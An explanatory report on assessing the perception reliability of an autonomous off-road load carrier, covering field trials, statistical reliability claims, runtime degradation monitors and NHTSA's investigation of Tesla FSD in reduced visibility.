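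In *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles*, Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues (2026) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) tested a Milrem Themis, a tracked load carrier, with driving software that needs neither a preset path nor precise satellite positioning. They defined benchmark routes, from open fields and dirt roads to narrow trails and forest, so that they could test later versions on the same ground. The vehicle coped with open terrain and wide vehicle trails but struggled in dense vegetation and narrow passages, partly because its software could not classify types of terrain. FFI does not consider the system ready for operational use.

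Thoresen and colleagues also found that randomness influenced the vehicle's decisions. A vehicle that passes between two trees today may not attempt the gap tomorrow, or may hit a tree, in the same light and on the same route. A single successful demonstration is therefore poor evidence of reliability, and each benchmark route needs repeated runs.

The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) tests many vehicles on the same tasks. In June 2026, 21 teams took part at a military training area in Thun, Switzerland. One of the five scenarios closely resembles the carrier's work. According to ELROB's *Transport* (2025), a vehicle able to carry at least 150 kg follows a human guide between two camps about 300 m apart. It then shuttles between the camps on its own as many times as it can in about 30 minutes. The ground includes ditches, steep slopes, narrow passages and possibly areas without satellite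 positioning.

ELROB's draft *Concept & Rules* (2025) forbids teams from inspecting the test area beforehand, although they can ask for sensor recordings from it. The organisers place moving obstacles and may block a path that was open for the previous team. They also warn of dust and smoke. This makes the test hard to rehearse, but it also means that teams may face slightly different conditions.

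Diehl Defence won the transport scenario at ELROB 2026 with its Ziesel vehicle. Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026), the organiser's review, reports substantial progress in autonomy but no system that fully met all the requirements. Many vehicles had serious difficulty in woods, especially in narrow passages or when something moved in front of them. The Norwegian results agree, and because the two trials used different terrain and mostly different software, this is good evidence that vegetation remains a general weakness. Neither source gives failure rates by light or dust, so an assessor cannot use them for those rows of the carrier's domain table.

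Such trials also expose faults that no perception test would cover. The Community Practitioner's *ELROB 2026* (2026), a visitor's account, describes a team whose motor controller failed before its run in the transport scenario. Half the team drove to Stuttgart overnight for a spare part. Another team lost its radio link in the rescue scenario and could continue only with borrowed equipment.

At ELROB, an assistant walks with the vehicle and must press the emergency stop if anyone is in danger, but every press lowers the team's score. This rewards autonomy in a competition, but it would be a bad rule for a safety test such as the carrier's trials because it would give the person with the button a reason to wait. The Mississippi team used a better rule, which counted a run as a collision if the operator stopped the vehicle just before an impact.

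## Turning test results into a reliability claim

Suppose the developer stages 50 encounters in dust, and the carrier detects the mannequin every time. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A carrier that misses one person in 50 on average has a 36% chance of completing 50 independent trials without a miss.

### What a failure-free run proves

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability of *n* failure-free trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is the value of *p* at which this drops to 5%:

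*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After 50 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is 5.8%, because a model with a higher failure probability would pass all 50 less than 5% of the time. The same calculation can be solved for *n*, the number of trials that a claim needs.

| Failure probability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
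|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Under 1 in 20,000 | about 59,900 | about 94,900 |

The last row is the carrier's requirement. At five minutes a run, a crew would need about 500 ten-hour days to stage 59,900 encounters. Even a model that misses one person in 40,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, which allows no misses. Wiesbrock's formula gives a larger number, 630,000 encounters, because it also ensures that such a model has a 95% chance of passing.

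The right-hand column applies only if the tester decided in advance to allow one failure. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure. A model that fails in exactly 1% of trials then has a 7.6% chance of acceptance, instead of 5%. If the developer retrains the model to remove the failure, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different model. The same kind of calculation works for larger numbers of failures. The Mississippi vehicle's 12 failures in 200 runs give an upper limit of just under 10% on its failure rate.

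All these figures require independent trials, and ten runs through one dust cloud are not independent. Suppose 300 failure-free runs consist of ten in each of 30 clouds. If a cloud hides the mannequin either in all ten runs or in none, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. When outcomes within a cloud are less strongly correlated, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly the number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per cloud and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With *ρ* = 0.3, the 300 runs count as about 81 trials, and the limit is 3.6%.

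Failure-free results contain no information about *ρ*. The developer can learn something about it from the distance at which the model first detects the mannequin. If that distance varies much less within a cloud than between clouds, the runs are strongly correlated. The number of test days also matters, because runs on the same day share similar conditions. If very thick dust blows in on one day in 20, a five-day campaign has a 77% chance of missing it, whether the crew completes 30 runs or 3,000.

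### Weighting by the operational profile

A failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the quantity to estimate as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual operation. With a few discrete conditions, this probability is the sum of *wᵢpᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the share of scenarios in condition *i* and *pᵢ* is the failure rate in that condition.

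In the next example, clear air means visibility above 100 m, light dust 50–100 m and dense dust 25–50 m. The example uses failure rates far higher than the carrier's requirement allows, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of encounters | Contribution | Share after a change | Contribution after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 82% | 0.08% |
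| Light dust | 1% | 8% | 0.08% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Dense dust | 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 10% | 2.00% |
| Overall | | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 2.2% |

Dense dust accounts for 2% of encounters but 70% of failures. If a dry month raises it to 10% of encounters, the overall failure rate almost quadruples, even though the model is unchanged.

The weights also show which faults are worth fixing. Halving the failure rate in clear air would lower the original total from 0.57% to 0.53%, while halving it in dense dust would lower it to 0.37%. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A developer can fix many such faults without making the system noticeably safer. They argue that, for the same reason, reaching 100% on a coverage measure does not show how much risk remains.

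The test runs need not match the profile's mix of conditions, as long as the overall failure rate is calculated with the profile's weights. For a fixed number of runs, the estimate is most precise when each condition's share of the runs is proportional to *wᵢ*√(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)), where *wᵢ* is the condition's weight in the profile and *pᵢ* is its failure rate, estimated roughly from earlier tests. With 1,000 runs, this would give dense dust about 180 runs instead of 20 and reduce the standard error of the overall rate from 0.22 to 0.14 percentage points.

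The profile is itself an estimate. If a survey recorded dense dust in 4 of 200 encounters, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. With the share of clear air adjusted to match, the overall failure rate could be from 0.27% to 1.2%, even if the developer knew all three failure rates exactly.

When Herd and colleagues included this second uncertainty in their calculation for the road-vehicle detector, the expected share of people found remained 65%, but their measure of uncertainty was about 21 times as large as when they pooled all the results. The expected share stayed the same because they weighted each condition by its frequency in their own test images. The carrier's developer would have to use the frequencies at the site instead. Their method can also divide a result between conditions. If the carrier's sensors indicate light dust with 80% probability and dense dust with 20%,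 a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in light dust and 0.2 in dense dust. Wrong labels are more harmful than uncertain ones. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared better in fog than it was, because there were too few real foggy results to outweigh the mislabelled ones.

### The Liverpool reliability model

Three dust categories are coarse, and a model's failure rate may vary widely within each. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues, a group led from the University of Liverpool, apply the same weighted sum to much smaller regions of the input space. Their four-step method estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong.

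1. **Divide the input space into cells.** Each cell is small enough that all the inputs in it should have the same correct label. The recorded data indicate how small that is, through the shortest distance between two inputs with different labels.
2. **Estimate how likely each cell is in use.** The method places a smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps up, which gives a probability density. The density at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's volume, is its probability of use, *uᵢ*.
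3. **Estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each cell.** Software draws random inputs from the cell and counts the errors, which gives *λᵢ*. If the cell contains no labelled data, the classifier's own majority answer becomes the correct label. If it contains contradictory labels, the method sets *λᵢ* to 1.
4. **Combine the cells.** The overall estimate is the sum of E[*uᵢ*] E[*λᵢ*], where E stands for the expected value. The variance V is the sum of E[*λᵢ*]² V[*uᵢ*] + E[*uᵢ*]² V[*λᵢ*] + V[*uᵢ*] V[*λᵢ*], so doubt about either quantity widens the result. The upper limit is the estimate plus *z* standard deviations, with *z* = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

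In a two-dimensional demonstration with 62,500 cells, the average error rate per cell was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raised the average to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its errors in the region where inputs were most common.

An assessor should query two of the numbers. The classifier was wrong on 1.8% of the test data, almost four times the estimate, although test data that match the profile should estimate the same quantity. One possible reason is the rule for empty cells, which treats the classifier's answer as correct where it is consistently wrong, so those errors are not counted. The published upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but the method's formula gives 0.88% with the published variance of 0.000004. The published limit fits the formula only if the variance column actually holds standard deviations.

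Camera images have too many pixels for a complete set of cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images with an autoencoder, estimate the profile in the compressed space, and test a random sample of small regions around real images. They tried this on a physical UGV, a customised Jackal robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. They trained its detector twice, once normally and once on images altered to cause errors (adversarial training).

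| Average precision on test images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Parking sign | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Cycle sign | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Crossing sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Mean of the five | 0.988 | 0.801 |

The estimates of the misclassification probability stabilised as the number of sampled regions grew, but Dong and colleagues present them only as graphs. They conclude that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable if it reduces ordinary accuracy too much. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it improved reliability. The estimated misclassification probability fell from 31.5% to 9.7%, although the error rate on test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. This probability includes errors on slightly altered images, so it is useful as a forecast only if similar alterations occur in service.

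That condition is one of several assumptions that the carrier's developer would have to justify.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the carrier |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels lie a measurable distance apart, so each cell has one label | A dark jacket in dust may look almost the same as dust alone |
| The recorded data match the operational profile | Developers often collect extra data on rare conditions |
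| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | It may miss kneeling people every time |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Dust changes thousands of pixels together, unlike random noise |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One error in the estimated profile affects many cells |
| With images, the choice of sampled regions is the main source of uncertainty | The profile may be more uncertain |

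Dong and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify and that the random-guessing assumption is strong. Their case study also covers only classification. It leaves out where the object is, how early the detector reports it and whether the software keeps track of it, all of which matter for a worker in the carrier's path. The model is therefore mainly useful for the carrier because its structure requires the developer to state a profile and an error rate for each region.

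### Why driving distance alone is not enough

Another approach is to drive enough miles to demonstrate reliability directly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated road vehicles would have to go. In the United States, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have a death rate no higher than this, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

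Those figures assume a perfect record. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, far enough for about 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. Safer vehicles would have to drive even farther, because there would be fewer deaths to count. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to support a claim about their rates.

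*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This criticism does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact binomial formula, and the inaccuracy makes little difference when the expected count is 96.

ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning to set when a road test can end. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the vehicle must travel −ln(α)/*A* without a hazardous event, where *A* is the tolerable rate of such events per unit distance and α is the accepted risk of passing a vehicle whose true rate is exactly *A*. With α = 5%, the distance is 3.0/*A*. The vehicle fails if a single hazardous event occurs before then. The route must also include enough of the relevant hazardous situations, since miles on an empty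 road provide hardly any evidence about pedestrians.

The carrier's tolerable rate is one collision per million hours, so the rule requires three million hours without a collision. Fifty carriers working 4,000 hours a year would need 15 years, during which the developer would certainly change the software. Counting missed detections is quicker. At two encounters per ten-hour shift, the same fleet would reach the required 59,900 encounters in a year and a half. The time saved depends entirely on the assumption that only one miss in ten ends in a collision, and someone would still have to find the misses on independent video. The fleet would also be working among people before anyone had shown it was safe, so the developer needs other evidence first.

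Some developers look at the trend instead. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's automated cars. Such models extrapolate the improvement that comes from fixing faults. Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that a growth model that usually predicts well can occasionally be seriously wrong.

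### What prior evidence adds

RAND's calculation leaves out what the developer knew before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues for rigorously combining operational tests with evidence from design and verification. Bayesian inference can do this. The assessor uses the earlier evidence to set a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the reliability claim is true, given the prior and the test results.

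A complete prior requires far more detail than the evidence usually supports. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a few statements, such as "we are 90% confident that the model misses at most one person in 100,000". It then considers every prior that fits them and uses the one least favourable to the claim. After *n* failure-free trials, the confidence that the failure rate is at most *b* is at least

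*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ],

where *a* is the initial confidence that the rate is at most *t*. In this worst case the model is either only just as good as expected, with rate *t*, or only just too bad, with a rate slightly above *b*. For the carrier, *t* is 1 in 100,000 and *b* is 1 in 20,000.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 20,000 |
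|---|---|
| 50% | about 73,600 |
| 80% | about 39,000 |
| 90% | about 18,700 |

With an initial confidence of 90%, the developer needs fewer than a third of the 59,900 encounters in the zero-failure table, but with 50% the developer needs more than 59,900, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated.

The claim therefore depends heavily on whether the 90% is justified. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal interviews with experts, who consider independent test results, development records and experience with comparable systems. They also recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values. For the carrier, a good record on paved roads is weak support for 90% confidence in its performance in dust. The developer also must not use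 the same tests both to justify the prior and as trials.

Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that recording failures in more detail can make lost confidence harder, or even impossible, to recover. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by overlooking a danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, further successes can restore the lost confidence, but if it also records which kind, one failure can permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. This happens when the prior evidence limits only the total failure rate, because a good monitor might then be one whose only failures are false alarms, and a single overlooked danger rules that monitor out. If the evidence also sets a minimum rate for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but in one of their examples this takes about a thousand times as many successes as one would expect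 from the less detailed log. The carrier's log should therefore always record missed people separately from unnecessary stops.

They also tested the assumption that trials are independent. When the assessor had any doubt about it, the guaranteed confidence first rose with the number of failure-free trials but eventually fell towards zero. A reliable system would produce a very long run of successes, but so could an unreliable one if easy conditions persist for long periods. More runs on calm, clear days may therefore add no evidence that the vehicle is reliable in dust.

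### A complete claim

Suppose the developer completes 3,000 independent encounters, drawn at random from the profile of 90% clear air, 8% light dust and 2% dense dust, and the model misses nobody. The overall upper limit is 0.1%. Only about 60 of the encounters took place in dense dust, so the limit there is 4.9%. The claim should state both:

> Perception software version 4.2, running on carriers with sensor set B, misses at most 1 in 1,000 people on or entering the planned path, at 95% confidence. A person counts as missed if the software has not reported them by the time they are 17.7 m away at speeds up to 8 m/s, or 7.7 m away at speeds up to 4 m/s. The claim applies by day, on dry tracks, to people who stand, walk, crouch or kneel. The carrier may travel at up to 8 m/s in visibility of at least 50 m, and at up to 4 m/s in visibility of 25–50 m. The 1 in 1,000 figure assumes that 90%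 of encounters occur in visibility above 100 m, 8% at 50–100 m and 2% at 25–50 m, with postures in the proportions recorded at the site. For visibility of 25–50 m alone, the evidence supports only a claim that the software misses at most 1 in 20 people.

This claim is still 20 times weaker than the carrier's requirement. Salako and Muhammad limit such results to the period between significant updates or changes in the environment, so the claim also expires when the software changes. If dense dust rises to 10% of encounters and clear air falls to 82%, the same 3,000 results support an overall limit of only about 1 in 200. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the profile with conditions at the site.

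## Detecting degradation while the vehicle is driving

Under the developer's reliability claim, the carrier may drive at 8 m/s only where visibility is at least 50 m. If dust from a truck cuts visibility to 30 m and the carrier doesn't detect the change, it continues at a speed that nobody has tested in such dust. A runtime monitor has to detect the change within about a second. It has to rely on indirect signs rather than a count of missed people, because the vehicle receives no information about whom it has missed.

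### Checks on the sensors

The simplest signs are in the raw sensor data, before the perception model processes them.

| Check | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Image areas that stay the same while the carrier moves | Mud on the lens, dead pixels | A thin, even film; any dirt while the carrier stands still |
| Share of saturated pixels | Low sun, headlights, a dazzling lamp | Dust, fog, darkness |
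| Number of lidar points | A blocked window, a failed laser, standing water | Strong sunlight; dust that returns its own echoes |
| Lidar intensity from known targets | Dirt on the window, fog or dust along the beam | Dust to either side of the beam |
| Positioning receiver's error estimate | Lost or jammed satellite signals | False signals, a wrong heading |
| Age of the latest data | A sensor that has stopped | A sensor that sends poor data on time |
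| Disagreement between sensors | A fault in one of them | Any cause that affects both |

Measuring saturation over the whole camera image can miss glare that hides a person in the vehicle's path. In an image with a 60° field of view, a standing worker 17.7 m away covers about 0.4% of the pixels. If the alarm threshold is 2% saturated pixels, glare can cover five times the worker's area without triggering the alarm. The developer should therefore measure saturation separately in the part of the image that shows the planned path.

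Lidar point counts have a similar weakness. A pulse that hits a dust cloud still produces a point, so the total can stay normal while the lidar records nothing of the track behind the cloud. Counting only the points on the ground more than 10 m ahead would reveal the missing track data.

Intensity is more informative, but dirt on the window can look like dust in the air. A second reflective post helps to separate them. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of the clear-air signal that return from posts in the same direction at distances *R*₁ and *R*₂. Dirt weakens both echoes by the same factor, whereas dust along the track weakens the farther one more. The extinction coefficient between the posts is therefore

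*a* = ln(*s*₁/*s*₂) / (2(*R*₂ − *R*₁)).

Suppose visibility is 100 m and a film of mud passes half the light each way. Posts at 10 m and 20 m return 11.4% and 5.2% of their clear-air signals, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.039 per metre. From the farther post alone, the carrier would estimate a visibility of 53 m. However, a cloud entirely in front of the nearer post weakens both echoes by the same factor, as dirt does, so the carrier would attribute the loss to dirt. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm for any large loss of signal, whatever its apparent cause.

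A falsified satellite position is hard to detect if it shifts slowly. The carrier can check the position against the motion measured by its wheels and lidar, but that measurement also drifts. If the drift is 1% of the distance travelled, a false position could shift by 8 cm a second at top speed without being detected, and would reach the carrier's 0.5 m error limit in about six seconds. Surveyed landmarks, such as the reflective posts, provide a reference that does not drift.

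Checking for disagreement between sensors works worst when two sensors fail together. In the earlier fog example, the share of people whom both the camera and the lidar missed rose from 0.3% in clear air to 81% in fog. The share on whom they disagreed rose only from 11% to 18%, because when both sensors miss a person, they both report an empty track.

None of these checks would notice a kneeling worker whom the model fails to recognise through clean sensors in clear air.

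### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the threat they address:

- An **ODD monitor** checks whether conditions are within the limits of the operational design domain.
- An **out-of-distribution monitor** checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An **out-of-model-scope monitor** looks for signs that this particular model is making an error, even on familiar input.

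The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the corresponding gaps with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

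Authors use these terms differently. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for all of these gaps. Many published out-of-distribution detectors examine the model's internal values, so Dario and colleagues would class them as out-of-model-scope monitors. An assessor should therefore ask which data a monitor uses, because a monitor that depends on the perception model's own calculations is more likely to fail along with it.

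#### Checking the conditions

An ODD monitor can be a short list of rules. If *xⱼ* is the measured value of condition *j*, and *Lⱼ* and *Uⱼ* are its limits, the monitor raises an alarm when

*xⱼ* < *Lⱼ* or *xⱼ* > *Uⱼ* for any *j*.

For the carrier, the limits are the response points in its domain table, plus rules for combinations such as dust at night. Engineers can verify these rules like other conventional software, which is the main advantage of this kind of monitor. However, the monitor depends entirely on its measurements, which take time. The carrier's rain sensor reports a one-minute average. If a shower of 20 mm/h starts suddenly, the average takes six seconds to reach the response point of 2.0 mm/h, and the carrier drives 48 m in that time.

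#### Checking resemblance to the training data

Out-of-distribution monitors can also react to causes that the ODD does not list. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. This happens when a model trained on daytime images is given night images, when a camera blurs, when a worn sensor mount vibrates, or when software reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius.

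One widely used measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The monitor calculates a few properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and puts them in a vector **z**. It then computes

*d*² = (**z** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**),

where **μ** is the average of **z** over the training images and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the properties vary and how they vary together.

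Suppose brightness and the number of edges have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, so brighter images usually have more edges. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both properties has a *d*² of 2.5. If it is instead 1.5 standard deviations *below* average in edges, its *d*² is 22.5. If the properties follow a normal distribution, only 1% of images like those in training have a *d*² above 9.2, so the second image raises an alarm. Sunlit dust could produce such an image, and separate limits on brightness and edges would have missed it.

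An unfamiliar object, such as a worker on a ladder, barely changes these whole-image properties, so detecting it requires a method that interprets what the image contains.

#### Checking the model

Dario and colleagues use a box-abstraction monitor to look for the model's own errors. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained model on the training images. For each correct detection, store the values in the last layer before the output as a vector **f**.
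2. Group similar vectors into clusters.
3. For each cluster *k*, record the lowest value *lₖⱼ* and the highest value *uₖⱼ* of every component *j*. These ranges define a box *Bₖ*.
4. During operation, raise an alarm if the vector behind a detection lies outside all the boxes.

The alarm condition is **f** ∉ *B*₁ ∪ … ∪ *B_K*, where *Bₖ* = {**f** : *lₖⱼ* ≤ *fⱼ* ≤ *uₖⱼ* for every *j*}.

This design has a serious limitation for a vehicle that works near people. The monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the model detects nobody. An empty result is suspicious during an aircraft's landing approach, because a runway should always be in view, but on the carrier's track it is usually correct and so cannot by itself indicate a fault.

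Other methods can at least partly address missed detections. Dario and colleagues mention a monitor that learns to predict which traffic signs a detector has missed, and others that check for detections that suddenly disappear. A worker cannot leave open ground within a tenth of a second, so if her detection disappears between two frames, the carrier should assume she is still there. This check works only if the model has already detected her at least once.

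### Testing the monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported a false one.

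The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the limits of a normal approach, but not the weather, which the dataset did not record. The out-of-distribution monitor was simpler than one based on Mahalanobis distance. It checked brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges separately, and rejected an image if any of them fell in an extreme range, such as the outermost 1% of the training distribution. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

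| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. However, the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images to catch errors in 9.7% of them, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. An image that passed all three monitors was only slightly more trustworthy than an unchecked one. Dario and colleagues consider the current loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

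This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for. If the network happens to find the runway from an angle outside the ODD, rejecting the image counts as a false alarm in this comparison, even though the developer has no evidence that the network is reliable at that angle.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not detect the corruption because the aircraft's recorded position and orientation stayed the same. The table shows some results for the other two monitors, again as shares of all images.

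| Corruption | Images with errors | Errors missed by out-of-distribution monitor | Good images it rejected | Errors missed by out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| Extreme brightness | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |

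The out-of-distribution monitor missed no errors in extreme brightness or heavy noise because it rejected every image. In heavy fog it rejected about 95% of images, although the network was correct in 71% of them. A carrier with this monitor would hardly move in such fog. Stopping might be the right decision, but site operators should know about this behavior before buying the vehicle.

The monitor's response to frosted blur is worrying because this corruption resembles a dirty or scratched lens. The blur nearly doubled the share of images with errors, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of images, compared with 19.1% without corruption. The four image properties evidently changed too little to trigger more rejections. This is a good reason to keep the carrier's separate check for dirt on the lens.

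### Choosing the threshold

Every monitor has a threshold, and adjusting it to miss less degradation causes more false alarms. Suppose the carrier works a 480-minute shift and its perception is degraded for 2% of it, or 9.6 minutes.

| Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Degraded minutes flagged | Degraded minutes missed | Good minutes flagged | Share of flagged time that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
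| 80% and 0.1% | 7.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 95% and 1% | 9.1 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 34% |
| 99% and 5% | 9.5 | 0.1 | 23.5 | 71% |

The middle setting flags about nine degraded minutes and five good ones. It flags that many good minutes at a false-alarm rate of 1% because good minutes outnumber degraded ones by 49 to one. At a cleaner site, where degradation occurs 0.2% of the time, 84% of the flagged time would be false alarms. The combined runway monitors caught 48% of errors and rejected 39% of good images. At that rejection rate, the carrier would lose about three hours of good working time per shift.

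The safety requirement can help in choosing between the settings. This example uses the earlier illustrative miss rate of 20% in dense dust and assumes that encounters with people are spread evenly over the shift. With 95% detection, the carrier is in undetected degradation for 0.1% of the time, so it misses 0.02% of all people for this reason, or one in 5,000. That is four times the permitted rate of one in 20,000. With 99% detection, the figure is one in 25,000, which meets the requirement but leaves little room for misses in good conditions. This setting also produces nearly 24 minutes of false alarms per shift. If people mostly work where the dust is, even 99% detection does not meet the requirement.

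A detection rate measured in minutes can also hide whether a monitor detects episodes late or misses them completely. If trucks cause the 9.6 degraded minutes and each cloud lasts about five seconds, the carrier meets about 115 clouds in a shift. A monitor that detects 95% of degraded time might recognise every cloud a quarter of a second late, after the carrier has travelled 2 m, or it might miss six clouds completely. The developer should report how many episodes the monitor misses and how late it detects the others.

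Raising an alarm on a single frame can also produce many false alarms. At ten frames a second, the good part of the shift contains about 282,000 frames, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame produces about 2,800 false alarms, or one every ten seconds on average. Developers can suppress most of them by requiring several alarms in a row. Five in a row would almost never occur if false alarms were independent, but a harmless shadow or puddle can trigger the monitor for many consecutive frames, so developers need recordings from the site to measure how much the rule helps.

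Five consecutive alarms take about 0.5 s, during which the carrier travels 4 m at top speed, and a single frame without an alarm restarts the count. If the monitor has an independent 95% chance of detecting degradation in each frame, it raises five alarms in a row within seven frames only 85% of the time. A rule that requires any five alarms in the last seven frames detects the degradation 99.6% of the time and still suppresses isolated false alarms.

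The delay adds to the carrier's stopping distance. If dust suddenly blinds the sensors, the carrier travels 4 m before the monitor raises the alarm, another 4 m before the brakes take effect and 10.7 m while braking, a total of 18.7 m without useful perception. With the 3 m margin, a safe stop requires that the model confirmed 21.7 m of clear track just before the dust arrived and that nobody steps onto that track before the carrier stops.

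### Tesla's degradation detection

A long-running investigation by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, shows what can go wrong when a monitor reacts too late or not at all. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a human driver's supervision. FSD perceives the road with cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

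NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, and six more incidents for analysis. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

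The alleged defect is that Tesla's FSD fails to detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An assessor should fear this combination most, because the perception model and its monitor fail in the same encounter. A plausible reason is that both depended on the same cameras, but NHTSA has not published a finding on the cause.

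Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA also cites Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The Independent, in an article on a separate FSD investigation, reported that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. A UGV developer cannot rely on that argument, because the vehicle has nobody on board to intervene.

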